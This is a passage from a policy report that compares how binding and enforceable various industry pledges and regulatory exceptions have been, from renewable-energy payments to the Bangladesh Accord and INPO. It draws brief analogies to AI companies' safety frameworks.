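- Certificates required: 0.30 × 1,000,000 = 300,000
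- Shortfall: 300,000 − 270,000 = 30,000
- Payment: 30,000 × $40 = $1.2 million

The supplier does not need permission or an excuse. It saves $60,000 by buying certificates if they cost $38, and the same amount by paying the state if they cost $42. This closely resembles the priced exception in the trade models.

In 2023 suppliers met about 347,000 of the 7.6 million megawatt-hours they owed under the main standard by paying a total of $13.9 million, according to the department's *2023 Annual Compliance Report* (2026). The payment under a second standard, for clean energy, was only $35. The same certificates counted toward either standard, and suppliers could save spare ones for later years. Using a spare certificate right away would avoid a $35 payment, but saving it could avoid a $40 payment under the main standard later. Because of this $5 difference, suppliers saved about a million certificates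 and paid the $35 on 98 percent of what they still owed under the clean energy standard.

Heavy use can have causes other than a low price. Suppliers also paid for 83 percent of a third obligation, which rewards clean power at times of peak demand, but there the payment worked as a safety valve because there were not enough certificates to buy. Barbose does blame low payments for large shortfalls in Delaware and Maryland. Owners of certificates presumably sell them in neighbouring states, where the payments are higher.

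The state has to spend the money on renewable power, lower emissions or lower costs for customers, according to the department's *Compliance Procedures for Retail Electricity Suppliers*. The public therefore gets something for each megawatt-hour a supplier falls short, though not necessarily soon. *Mass. Clean Energy Trust Funds Grow amid Project Financing Challenges* (Lamson, 2024) described a "massive influx" of payments while clean energy projects in the region were struggling.

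Massachusetts can usually collect what suppliers owe. Sixty of its 62 suppliers complied in 2023, and the other two together owed about $56,000. Most suppliers must provide a bond or similar security of up to $1 million in advance. When one supplier failed to comply in 2022, the state took the full $1 million and was still owed about $92,000. AI companies have not put up any comparable security for their pledges.

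A government can also weaken a priced rule by lowering the price. The Massachusetts payment fell in steps from $71.57 in 2020 to $40 by 2023, according to the department's *Notices and Updates*. Other states have changed the obligation itself. Since January 2025, Arizona has repealed its standard and New Jersey has temporarily frozen its main target. Still, these changes required a decision by public officials rather than by the companies that had to comply.

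The standards have probably added a good deal of renewable power, but it is hard to say how much because some of the growth they required would have happened anyway. Barbose calculates that the standards and similar clean electricity rules required growth equal to 40 percent of the increase in American renewable generation since 2000, excluding hydropower.

### A tax discount that companies can keep for a fee

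Britain taxes the energy that businesses use. Companies in energy-intensive industries can get a discount of up to 92 percent on the electricity tax and 89 percent on the gas tax if they sign a Climate Change Agreement, as the Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* (2025) explains. In return, they accept an efficiency or carbon target, based on one that the government negotiates with their trade association. A company that misses its target can keep the discount by paying a buy-out fee for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide. The fee rose from £12 for 2013 and 2014 to £25 for 2024.

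Companies often use this exception. In 2024, 54.5 percent of the groups of facilities that reported on time missed their targets. They were over by an average of 1,257 tonnes, which would cost £31,425. The agency sent 1,787 bills, and companies paid 1,502 of them by the deadline, for a total of £40.2 million. The others presumably paid late or lost the discount.

Paying the buy-out fee is often the sensible choice. The *Evaluation of second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2022) estimated that participants gained between £185 million and £450 million a year overall, based on their energy use in 2017 and 2018. Buy-out fees for those two years came to £28.9 million, or about £14 million a year. The large discount gives companies a strong reason to join and report their emissions, but little reason to cut an extra tonne, because they can keep the discount by paying £25 a tonne instead. If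 cutting a tonne costs £40, a company will pay the fee.

The fee is partly a compromise with industry. When the UK government raised it from £12 to £14, it said it wanted to restore the fee's value after inflation and to balance a strong incentive against the financial impact on participants. Under a new version of the scheme, which began in January 2026, the fee depends on the energy tax rate.

The targets seem to have been too easy overall and badly matched to individual companies. After adjusting for changes in output, the agency found that emissions in 2024 were 23.0 percent below their 2018 level, although companies that exactly met their targets would have cut them by only 9.7 percent. More than half of the groups missed their targets, but some of the others beat theirs by a very wide margin, and one group accounted for about 12 percent of the total surplus.

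The first version of the scheme looks even more lenient. According to AEA's *Climate Change Agreements*, over 99 percent of the facilities that reported in one period kept their discounts, although only 38 of 54 industry sectors had met their targets outright. Companies may have worked hard to keep a valuable discount. The Environment Agency does not claim that the agreements caused the cuts, and its figures come from the companies, though it audits some of them.

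### Asking other countries for permission

Payments are poorly suited to harm that money cannot easily repair, such as damage to the ozone layer. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, instead required countries to ask permission to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide, after they were due to stop. The United States ended production for non-essential uses on 31 December 2004. According to the UN Environment Programme's page *Methyl bromide*, the uses that the treaty limits had been phased out worldwide by January 2015.

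The treaty's members agreed on the conditions for exceptions in 1997, years before any of them needed one. Under UNEP's *Decision IX/6*, a use is "critical" only if going without the pesticide would significantly disrupt a market and no feasible substitute exists. The country must also minimise the use, draw on existing stocks first, and show that it is trying to find and approve alternatives. Developed countries must have research programmes.

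American growers, for example, apply to the EPA, and the US government then nominates the uses it supports. A panel of technical and economic experts reviews the nominations and makes recommendations. The members of the treaty decide every year, so a grower cannot rely on getting the same exemption again. A country pays no fee, but it has to prepare a case and may get less than it asked for.

The early exemptions were large. Morrissey (2006) reports in *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that some governments and environmental advocates resisted them. Exemptions were a key issue at an extraordinary meeting of the treaty's members in 2004. For 2009, the fifth year of the ban, the United States still asked for methyl bromide exemptions equal to 19.5 percent of its 1991 level, to cover 15 crops or uses, according to the EPA's *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout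 of Methyl Bromide*. The panel's advice could not fully protect the process from politics, because countries that wanted exemptions also took part in the decisions.

The exemptions did shrink, however. The EPA's *List of Critical Uses* lists ginger, tobacco, golf courses, cocoa beans and pistachios as American uses that lost their critical status as users moved to alternatives. UNEP's *Decision XXXIII/6* allowed Argentina 9.6 tonnes and Canada about 5 tonnes in 2022, and Australia 14.5 tonnes in 2023. Experts were still evaluating requests in 2024, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024* (2024). The exception lasted at least 19 years after the American ban, but it did not spread. The yearly review probably helped, because countries had to keep explaining why they had not yet found a substitute.

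Two other exceptions are looser. UNEP's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency after only notifying the treaty's secretariat. Experts then judge the use by the normal criteria and report to the next meeting. Economic theory predicts that people will abuse self-declared exceptions, but this one has a cap and a review afterwards. The cap was small in 1997 and is now larger than any of the three exemptions in Decision XXXIII/6. The treaty's limits also exclude methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment, so those uses do not need the yearly approval.

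### Substitutes that an aviation regulator must accept

American aviation rules cover a different problem, in which someone accepts the goal but wants to meet it another way. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that specifies the repair and the deadline. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directive (AD)* explains that other methods may also be acceptably safe.

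The FAA (2002) adopted a rule that lets anyone propose a different repair or deadline from the one in a directive. The proposal must list the specific actions and provide "an acceptable level of safety". It normally goes to the operator's FAA inspector, who can add comments, and then to the manager of the office that handles the directive. The operator may use the alternative "only if the manager approves it". The rule sets no payment, so the main burdens are producing the evidence and waiting for a decision.

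Suppose an FAA directive requires an airline to replace a bracket within 60 days, and the airline would rather reinforce it. The airline may well know more about the bracket than the FAA does, and its idea may be better, but it must follow the directive until it persuades the FAA manager to approve the alternative. An AI company that wants to replace a filter with customer identity checks usually decides on its own proposal.

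It is unclear how often the FAA approves alternatives or how safe they are. The rule also depends on a regulator with enough engineers to judge a proposal, and few public bodies yet have the expertise to judge AI safeguards.

### Changing the schedule together

The Montreal Protocol also has a revision clause. Its members expected that science would improve and that they would want to change the schedules for chemicals already under control. An ordinary amendment to the treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, which can take years. The members can "adjust" a schedule much faster, on the basis of regular scientific and technical assessments. The text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, and later changes to it give the steps:

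1. The secretariat sends the proposal to every member at least six months before the meeting.
2. The members try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds all members, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice goes out, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

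A country therefore usually has at least a year's warning. By comparison, Anthropic and OpenAI can change their frameworks alone and without notice.

The voting rule originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the heaviest users a good chance of blocking a change. The members later replaced this requirement with the separate majorities, according to UNEP.

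The members can use the procedure to make small scientific corrections as well as to set new deadlines. In one adjustment, they lowered methyl bromide's rating for ozone damage from 0.7 to 0.6, as the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. A country that used 100 tonnes now counted it as 60 units of damage instead of 70. Its baseline used the same rating, so the correction did not in itself let the country use more.

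The procedure allows changes that loosen the schedule, but a country that wants one has to persuade most of the others, who would also suffer from the extra damage.

The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about mid-century, according to a 2022 UN assessment described in ECO Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Emerges as a Powerful Climate Treaty*. The adjustment procedure is only part of the reason. Substitutes were also available for most uses, and a fund helped developing countries pay for them.

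### The European carmakers' missed target

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to reduce the average emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. This was a 25 percent cut from 1995, according to Transport & Environment's *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*. The promise had one number, one date and a standard test, which made it clearer than almost anything in an AI safety framework.

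ACEA attached conditions, including that suitable fuels would be available and that foreign competitors would make similar efforts. The second condition resembles a competitor clause, but the carmakers could hardly use it as an excuse, because the Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same level by 2009. Their intermediate targets were 165 to 175 grams by 2003 for the Japanese carmakers and 165 to 170 grams by 2004 for the Korean ones, according to DieselNet's *EU*.

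The European Commission and ACEA jointly monitored progress, and the Commission published yearly reports. An ACEA official told EurActiv, in an article carried by IEMA (2006), that manufacturers supplied the emissions figures until 2003, when national governments took over. Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport, complained that the official reports were regularly late and that the carmakers were not on course to meet the target. Its warning about the target proved correct, so outsiders could foresee the failure at least two years ahead, but they could do little about it.

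One reason was that the promise applied to the association as a whole. WRI's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* pointed out that the costs would probably fall unevenly on its members, in ways the public could not see. If one company sold more heavy cars, the others had to make up the difference, and nobody outside the industry could tell which company had broken the promise.

New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged 153.5 grams, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (2010). This figure includes Japanese and Korean cars, which had another year to reach their target. Earlier reports had reduced the figures by 0.7 percent to allow for a change in the test, which would have lowered the 2008 average by only about one gram. The promised 25 percent cut implies a 1995 level of about 187 grams. If that is right, the industry made roughly seven-tenths of the cut, though the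 agreement may not have caused all of it.

The Commission was expected to regulate if the carmakers failed. The threat was credible, since the EU did regulate, but it gave each company little incentive to do its share. The same law would apply to a carmaker whether it had done more than its share or nothing, and one that did too little gained ten years without binding limits.

In 2009 the European Union replaced the agreement with Regulation 443/2009, which set a binding average of 130 grams and phased it in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer's target depended on the weight of its cars. Until 2018 a manufacturer had to pay €5 per car for the first gram over its target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by two grams would owe €20 million, while under the 1998 agreement it would have owed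 nothing.

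## Pledges by insurers, clothing brands and nuclear operators

British insurers have limited their use of genetic tests since 2001, and American nuclear operators have graded one another's safety since the 1980s. Clothing brands spent five years getting factories in Bangladesh repaired under a pledge that trade unions could enforce through arbitration, and many of the brands then renewed it. In each case, someone other than the company itself could act on a breach. By contrast, Australian insurers mostly policed their own pledge on genetic tests, and Parliament replaced it with a law. A climate alliance that insurers could leave at any time lost more than half its members in about ten weeks.

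The industries differ in many ways besides the wording of their pledges, so the wording alone cannot explain which pledges lasted.

### British insurers and genetic tests

Someone who learns from a genetic test that they will probably die young has a good reason to buy a lot of life insurance. If many people do this and insurers cannot see the results, premiums rise for everybody. But if insurers can see the results, people may refuse a test that could save their lives.

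In 1995 a committee of British MPs recommended giving the insurance industry a year to propose a solution or face legislation. Lynne Jones, a member of the committee, recounted the episode in a 2001 parliamentary debate (Hansard, *Genetics and Insurance*). The government rejected the idea and trusted the industry. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) introduced a code in December 1997, according to *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* (Dixon, Horton and colleagues, 2024). Jones called the code "weak and ineffective" and thought it contained only what every ABI member would accept.

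The government had also set up a committee to decide which tests were reliable enough for insurers to use. By May 2001 it had approved only one, for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. That month the head of another official body, the Human Genetics Commission, accused the insurer Norwich Union of using an unapproved test for breast cancer risk, as reported in Insurance Journal's *U.K. Genetic Test Ban Controversy Continues* (2001).

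Insurers quickly improved their offers once ministers mentioned legislation. In May the ABI announced a two-year moratorium on using genetic test results for life policies of up to £100,000. By October it had agreed to extend the moratorium to five years and raise the limit to £500,000. This is roughly what the threat-of-law model predicts. The concession was also fairly cheap for insurers, because genetic test results came up in less than 0.1 percent of their business.

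In November 2001, after the deal, the government still said it would enforce the moratorium, by law if necessary, if it found "serious and persistent non-compliance" (Hansard (2001)). It repeated the warning two years later, when its committee was also independently scrutinising insurers' compliance (Hansard (2003)). The committee had needed some reform first, because one member, a geneticist nominated by the ABI, could have ended up judging his own application to approve a test. He stepped down in 2001.

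HM Government and the Association of British Insurers renewed the moratorium several times and replaced it in 2018 with an open-ended code. The *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2018) lets an insurer ask for the result of a predictive test, one taken by a person without symptoms, only if the code lists the test and the policy exceeds a set value. That value is still £500,000 for life insurance. Huntington's remains the only listed condition, and only for life insurance.

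A woman who carries a gene variant that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer can apply for £600,000 of life cover without disclosing it, because the code does not list the test for it. A man who has tested positive for Huntington's can withhold the result if he applies for £400,000 of cover, but must disclose it if he applies for £600,000 and the insurer asks. The protection is limited, because insurers can still consider family history and tests that confirm an existing illness.

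The ABI needs government approval to add a test. It must publish an application with evidence that the test is highly predictive and that keeping results from insurers would materially affect premiums. At least four independent experts then review the application, and the government decides within a year of publication. According to the latest review, the UK government's *Code on Genetic Testing and Insurance* (2026), the industry has not applied to add a condition in over 20 years. Insurers may be content with the present terms, but the procedure at least prevents them from adding tests gradually and unannounced.

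The code is weakest at checking compliance. Insurers report their own compliance and the complaints they receive to the ABI. The government finds it reassuring that they recorded only five complaints in 2024, but an applicant who pays too much may never suspect that a test was the reason. Insurers must tell applicants within ten working days whether a predictive test result affected the decision, but only if the applicant asks.

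*Predictive genetic testing for BRCA1/2 in a UK clinical cohort*, a study of people tested for inherited cancer risk, cites earlier research in which 20 percent of women with a harmful mutation reported insurance problems within a year of their test. This suggests that complaints are a poor measure of how many people have such problems. It does not show that insurers broke their promise, since many of these women would also have had a worrying family history.

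The code is not legally binding. A company that breaks it risks losing its ABI membership. A customer can sue or, if they have already bought a policy, go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. An applicant whom the insurer turned away may have fewer options. The government can also stop endorsing the code and legislate, which the industry probably most wants to avoid.

### Australia's moratorium and the law that replaced it

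Australian insurers adopted a similar promise in July 2019, after a parliamentary committee recommended one. Their trade body, the Financial Services Council, wrote it without the government as a partner. Insurers promised not to ask for or use genetic test results for policies with up to A$500,000 of death cover, with separate limits for other products.

The limits were low for the Australian market. The Australian Treasury's *Use of genetic testing results in life insurance underwriting* (2023) compared them with the average individual policy:

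| Type of cover | Moratorium limit | Average policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | A$500,000 | A$713,959 |
| Total and permanent disability | A$500,000 | A$849,128 |
| Trauma or critical illness | A$200,000 | A$207,414 |
| Income protection, per month | A$4,000 | A$7,706 |

A few very large policies can raise an average, so these figures do not show how many customers were above the limits. In Britain, 93 percent of new life policies in 2024 were below the limit. British insurers can use only the Huntington's test above the limit, whereas Australian insurers could use any genetic test.

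The limits applied to all of a person's policies combined, including those with other insurers. Exceeding the limit for one product also removed the protection from the rest of the application. In an example from the A-GLIMMER Project's *Australian Genetics and Life Insurance Moratorium* (2022), a person applies for A$5,000 a month of income protection and A$100,000 of trauma cover. Because the income protection is above its limit, the insurer may use genetic results to price both products, even though the trauma cover is well below its limit.

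Researchers led by Monash University evaluated the moratorium in A-GLIMMER, a study funded by the Australian government. Few voluntary pledges get such an evaluation. In its survey of health professionals who discuss genetic testing with patients, 39 percent (60 of 154) reported that patients still delayed tests because of worries about life insurance, and 18 percent reported that patients declined them. Professionals who answer such a survey may be more worried than most. Patients' fears also do not prove that insurers misbehaved, though removing those fears was one aim of the moratorium.

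The project also found that insurers had asked about genetic tests when the moratorium did not allow it, and that there was no effective way to enforce the rules or seek redress, according to Monash University's *Laws needed to prevent gene-based life insurance discrimination*. The project reported "instances" but not a rate, and its final report did not name the companies, as Insurance Business' *CALI responds to calls for ban on genetic test results* noted.

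The industry's own figures were more favourable. In the first half of 2021, insurers received 846 applications that included a genetic result. The result made no difference in 653, helped the applicant in 111 and counted against the applicant in 73. All 73 of those applicants wanted cover above the limits. These figures leave out anyone who avoided a test, or settled for a smaller policy, because they expected a bad outcome.

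The industry then strengthened its promise by dropping the 2024 expiry date. In July 2023 it also moved the moratorium into its Life Insurance Code of Practice, under a compliance committee that could impose financial sanctions (Insurance News' *Research backs case for laws around genetic testing results*). These changes might have worked better in 2019. By November 2023 the insurers' new trade body supported government regulation, to give Australians "peace of mind".

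The code's sanctions do little to help customers judge an insurer. Libatique (2026), in *Life insurance code breaches top 10,000 as sanctioned insurers stay unnamed*, reports that two insurers received sanctions but were not named, so brokers cannot take this into account. The 10,000 breaches concern the whole code, and there is no sign that many of them involve genetic testing.

On 1 April 2026, Parliament passed a ban with no financial limits, which took effect on 8 October. Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026) explains that an insurer commits an offence if it relies on underwriting that solicited or used protected genetic information, even if a contractor did the underwriting and even if the information did not affect the result. Asking for someone's full medical records can count as soliciting.

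The ban has one narrow exception, which lets an insurer use a result if the applicant knowingly provided it without the insurer asking for it, consented in writing to its use, and is no worse off for it. An insurer cannot satisfy these conditions by declaring them met, whereas an AI company can largely satisfy a competitor clause that way.

The maximum civil penalty for breaching the ban is A$1.65 million, according to Cueto's *Genetic testing ban for life insurers now in force* (2026). The securities regulator enforces the ban, and customers can complain to an outside body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) states that the government must review the ban every five years.

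The British terms look better than the Australian ones, because the limit covers nearly all policies and the government controls the list of tests. But the British code may have lasted partly because Britain has not studied deterrence as closely as Australia has, so its survival doesn't show that it worked where the Australian pledge failed. The 2026 review had only anecdotal reports that people were delaying tests over insurance, and it included a commitment to gather proper evidence before the next review in 2028.

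### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

Insurers in the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions of the businesses they insure to net zero by 2050. The United Nations convened the alliance in 2021 with eight founding members, including AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re. It had 30 members in March 2023 and no American ones, but many of its European members earned a large share of their premiums in the United States (S&P Global). American state officials therefore had considerable influence over them:

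- **Late March 2023.** Munich Re leaves, citing "material antitrust risks" (JD Supra). Zurich and Hannover Re follow in April.
- **16 May.** Republican attorneys general from 23 states send members a letter demanding information about their climate commitments.
- **22 May.** Swiss Re withdraws "with immediate effect", according to Rives (2023).
- **25 May.** AXA, which had chaired the alliance, leaves along with Allianz and SCOR. That makes seven prominent departures in less than two months, as Marsh (2023), in *ESG-Bashing Triggers More Defections From Insurer Climate Group*, counted.
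- **7 June.** The alliance's website lists 14 members.

In July the alliance stopped requiring members to set and publish targets, and in 2024 the UN replaced the alliance with a discussion forum that has no such requirement.

Companies left the alliance without anyone having proved that it was illegal. They did not say whether the antitrust allegations had merit, and the first four to leave said they remained committed to their climate goals but preferred to pursue them alone (Carrier Management (2023)). That may be true, but their departures turned a shared promise into separate ones that each company could revise without consulting anyone.

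Requiring a year's notice would not have removed the threat, which was outside the companies' control, but it might have forced members to contest the allegations or change the disputed terms instead of leaving. AI companies that agree to slow down together might also need government protection, since four of them already face an antitrust suit.

### Clothing brands after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors had visited factories in the building for Western buyers, but they mainly checked working conditions rather than the structure.

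For years, unions had been trying to get brands to sign a binding safety agreement. Two companies, PVH and Tchibo, signed one in 2012, but it needed four to take effect. Within weeks of the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse, dozens of brands signed its successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories.

The Accord was a five-year contract between the brands and trade unions. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, provided a neutral chair. The main terms were:

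- Engineers who worked for the Accord, not for any brand, inspected the factories against standards based on Bangladesh's building code.
- The Accord published each inspection report within about six weeks, with a schedule of repairs.
- Brands had to make their suppliers take part, and stop buying from any that refused after warnings.
- Brands had to negotiate terms with suppliers that made the repairs financially feasible, for example by paying higher prices or arranging loans.
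- If the steering committee could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

The contract still left brands some room. They promised to maintain their orders for two years, but only if the business was "commercially viable" for them. The term "financially feasible" is also imprecise, but an arbitrator, not the brand, would have decided what it meant, unlike with an AI company's "sufficiently minimize".

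The unions tested this in 2016 by bringing two cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They accused two global brands of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and failing to help make the repairs affordable. The brands argued that the unions had no right to bring claims yet, but in September 2017 the arbitrators allowed both cases to proceed. Both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million went toward repairs at more than 150 factories and the rest to a union fund for workers.

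That is about $13,000 per factory, too little for much structural work, although factory owners and other buyers were also supposed to contribute. The settlements kept the brands' names secret, so customers could not punish them, and the arbitrators never ruled on what "financially feasible" required. Still, the cases show that the contract could make a reluctant company pay, which no AI safety framework is known to have done.

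Most factories missed their original repair deadlines. By the end of the five years, the factories had fixed roughly 85 percent of the hazards that the first inspections found, but only a minority had finished every repair. Outsiders could follow each factory's progress because the Accord published the results.

Walmart, Gap, Target and other mostly North American companies refused to join the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, partly because of the legal liability. In July 2013 they set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered fewer factories. No union was a party to it, and members' enforceable duties were mainly to pay their share of the funding. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that did not improve. When it closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of their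 repairs.

This suggests that binding arbitration did not make all the difference, but the figures are not directly comparable, because each organisation reported its own and the Alliance ran for some months longer. Many factories also supplied brands in both programmes, so a repair that the Accord had demanded could count for the Alliance too. The Alliance might also have done less without a stricter rival for critics to compare it with. Still, its record suggests that independent engineers, published results and the threat of losing customers can achieve a lot even if nobody can sue the brands.

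The Accord and the Alliance diverged more clearly after 2018. The Alliance ended, and some of its members joined a less public successor. Many Accord brands signed a new binding agreement with the unions and renewed it in 2021 and 2023. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi courts forced the transfer of inspections in 2020 to a local council, which factory owners now control jointly with brands and unions. The brands remained legally bound to the unions but lost some control over who inspected the factories.

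### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators did almost the opposite, with strict private checks and very little disclosure. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

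INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shares the grade with the company but not the public.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, explains why private grades had any effect. INPO revealed them at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to sit among peers who knew it. Those peers had reason to care, because another serious accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds a plant's own insurance, with a current maximum of more than $150 million per reactor.

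A poor grade also raises a plant's insurance premiums, even if the plant has broken no law. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The insurer would have to pay for a damaged reactor, so it has its own reason to want accurate grades.

Embarrassment did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result, according to Rees. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top two executives soon left. INPO probably understood the plant's problems better than the NRC did, but the company acted only after the NRC closed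 the plant. Rees concluded that INPO's authority depended heavily on the regulator's backing.

The average American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s. INPO deserves some of the credit for this improvement, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and operators make more money when their reactors keep running. Every operator joined INPO, so members can't be compared with non-members.

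Defenders of the secrecy argue that plant staff speak more freely to visitors who will not publish what they say. Critics reply that people living near a plant cannot find out whether experts consider it badly run. A campaign group founded by Ralph Nader sued to obtain safety reports that INPO had given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. A court could similarly allow a government to withhold safety reports that an AI company volunteers.

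The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gave the critics a better argument. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the pressure. INPO had been evaluating the plant during the years the damage developed. The NRC had missed the damage too, so publishing INPO's grades might not have prevented it. But without the grades, outsiders could not judge whether INPO had given any warning.

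INPO's methods may also be hard to copy. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar body for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete with one another and guard their technology, while nuclear operators had mostly sold power in separate territories. AI companies are more like the oil companies in this respect. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic checking its safeguards would also learn a good deal about its technology.

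### Terms and origins compared

| Pledge | Who set the standard | Who checked | Who could change the terms | What a breach cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK insurers, since 2001 | Industry and government together | A public committee at first; now insurers report on themselves | Both sides together; the government decides on new tests | ABI membership, complaints, possible legislation |
| Australian insurers, 2019 to 2026 | The industry | The industry; from 2023 a code committee | The industry | Little at first; later, possible fines |
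| Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, 2021 to 2024 | Members, within shared rules | Mainly members' own reports | The alliance; any member could leave | Little beyond bad publicity |
| Bangladesh Accord, since 2013 | Brands and unions, using the building code | Independent engineers, who published results | Brands and unions together | Arbitration and a court-enforceable award |
| Bangladesh Alliance, 2013 to 2018 | The member companies | Engineers working for the Alliance, which published results | The member companies | Mainly expulsion or a claim for unpaid funding |
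| INPO, since 1979 | INPO, which the operators fund | Staff from INPO and other operators, in private | INPO and its members | Higher premiums, peer pressure, attention from the NRC |

The nuclear operators and the clothing brands agreed to outside checks only after a disaster. This is especially clear for the brands, since nearly all of them had turned down a similar agreement a year earlier. But a disaster does not guarantee a strong pledge. Responsible Care also followed one, and its members went more than a decade without outside audits.

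British insurers signed without a disaster to prompt them, but a minister was openly considering a law. Australian insurers were under less pressure. The parliamentary committee recommended a moratorium in 2018, but the government had still not responded three years later, so the industry had little reason to offer more than it did. Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance faced a legal threat from officials who wanted them to leave, and membership offered no benefit large enough to outweigh it.
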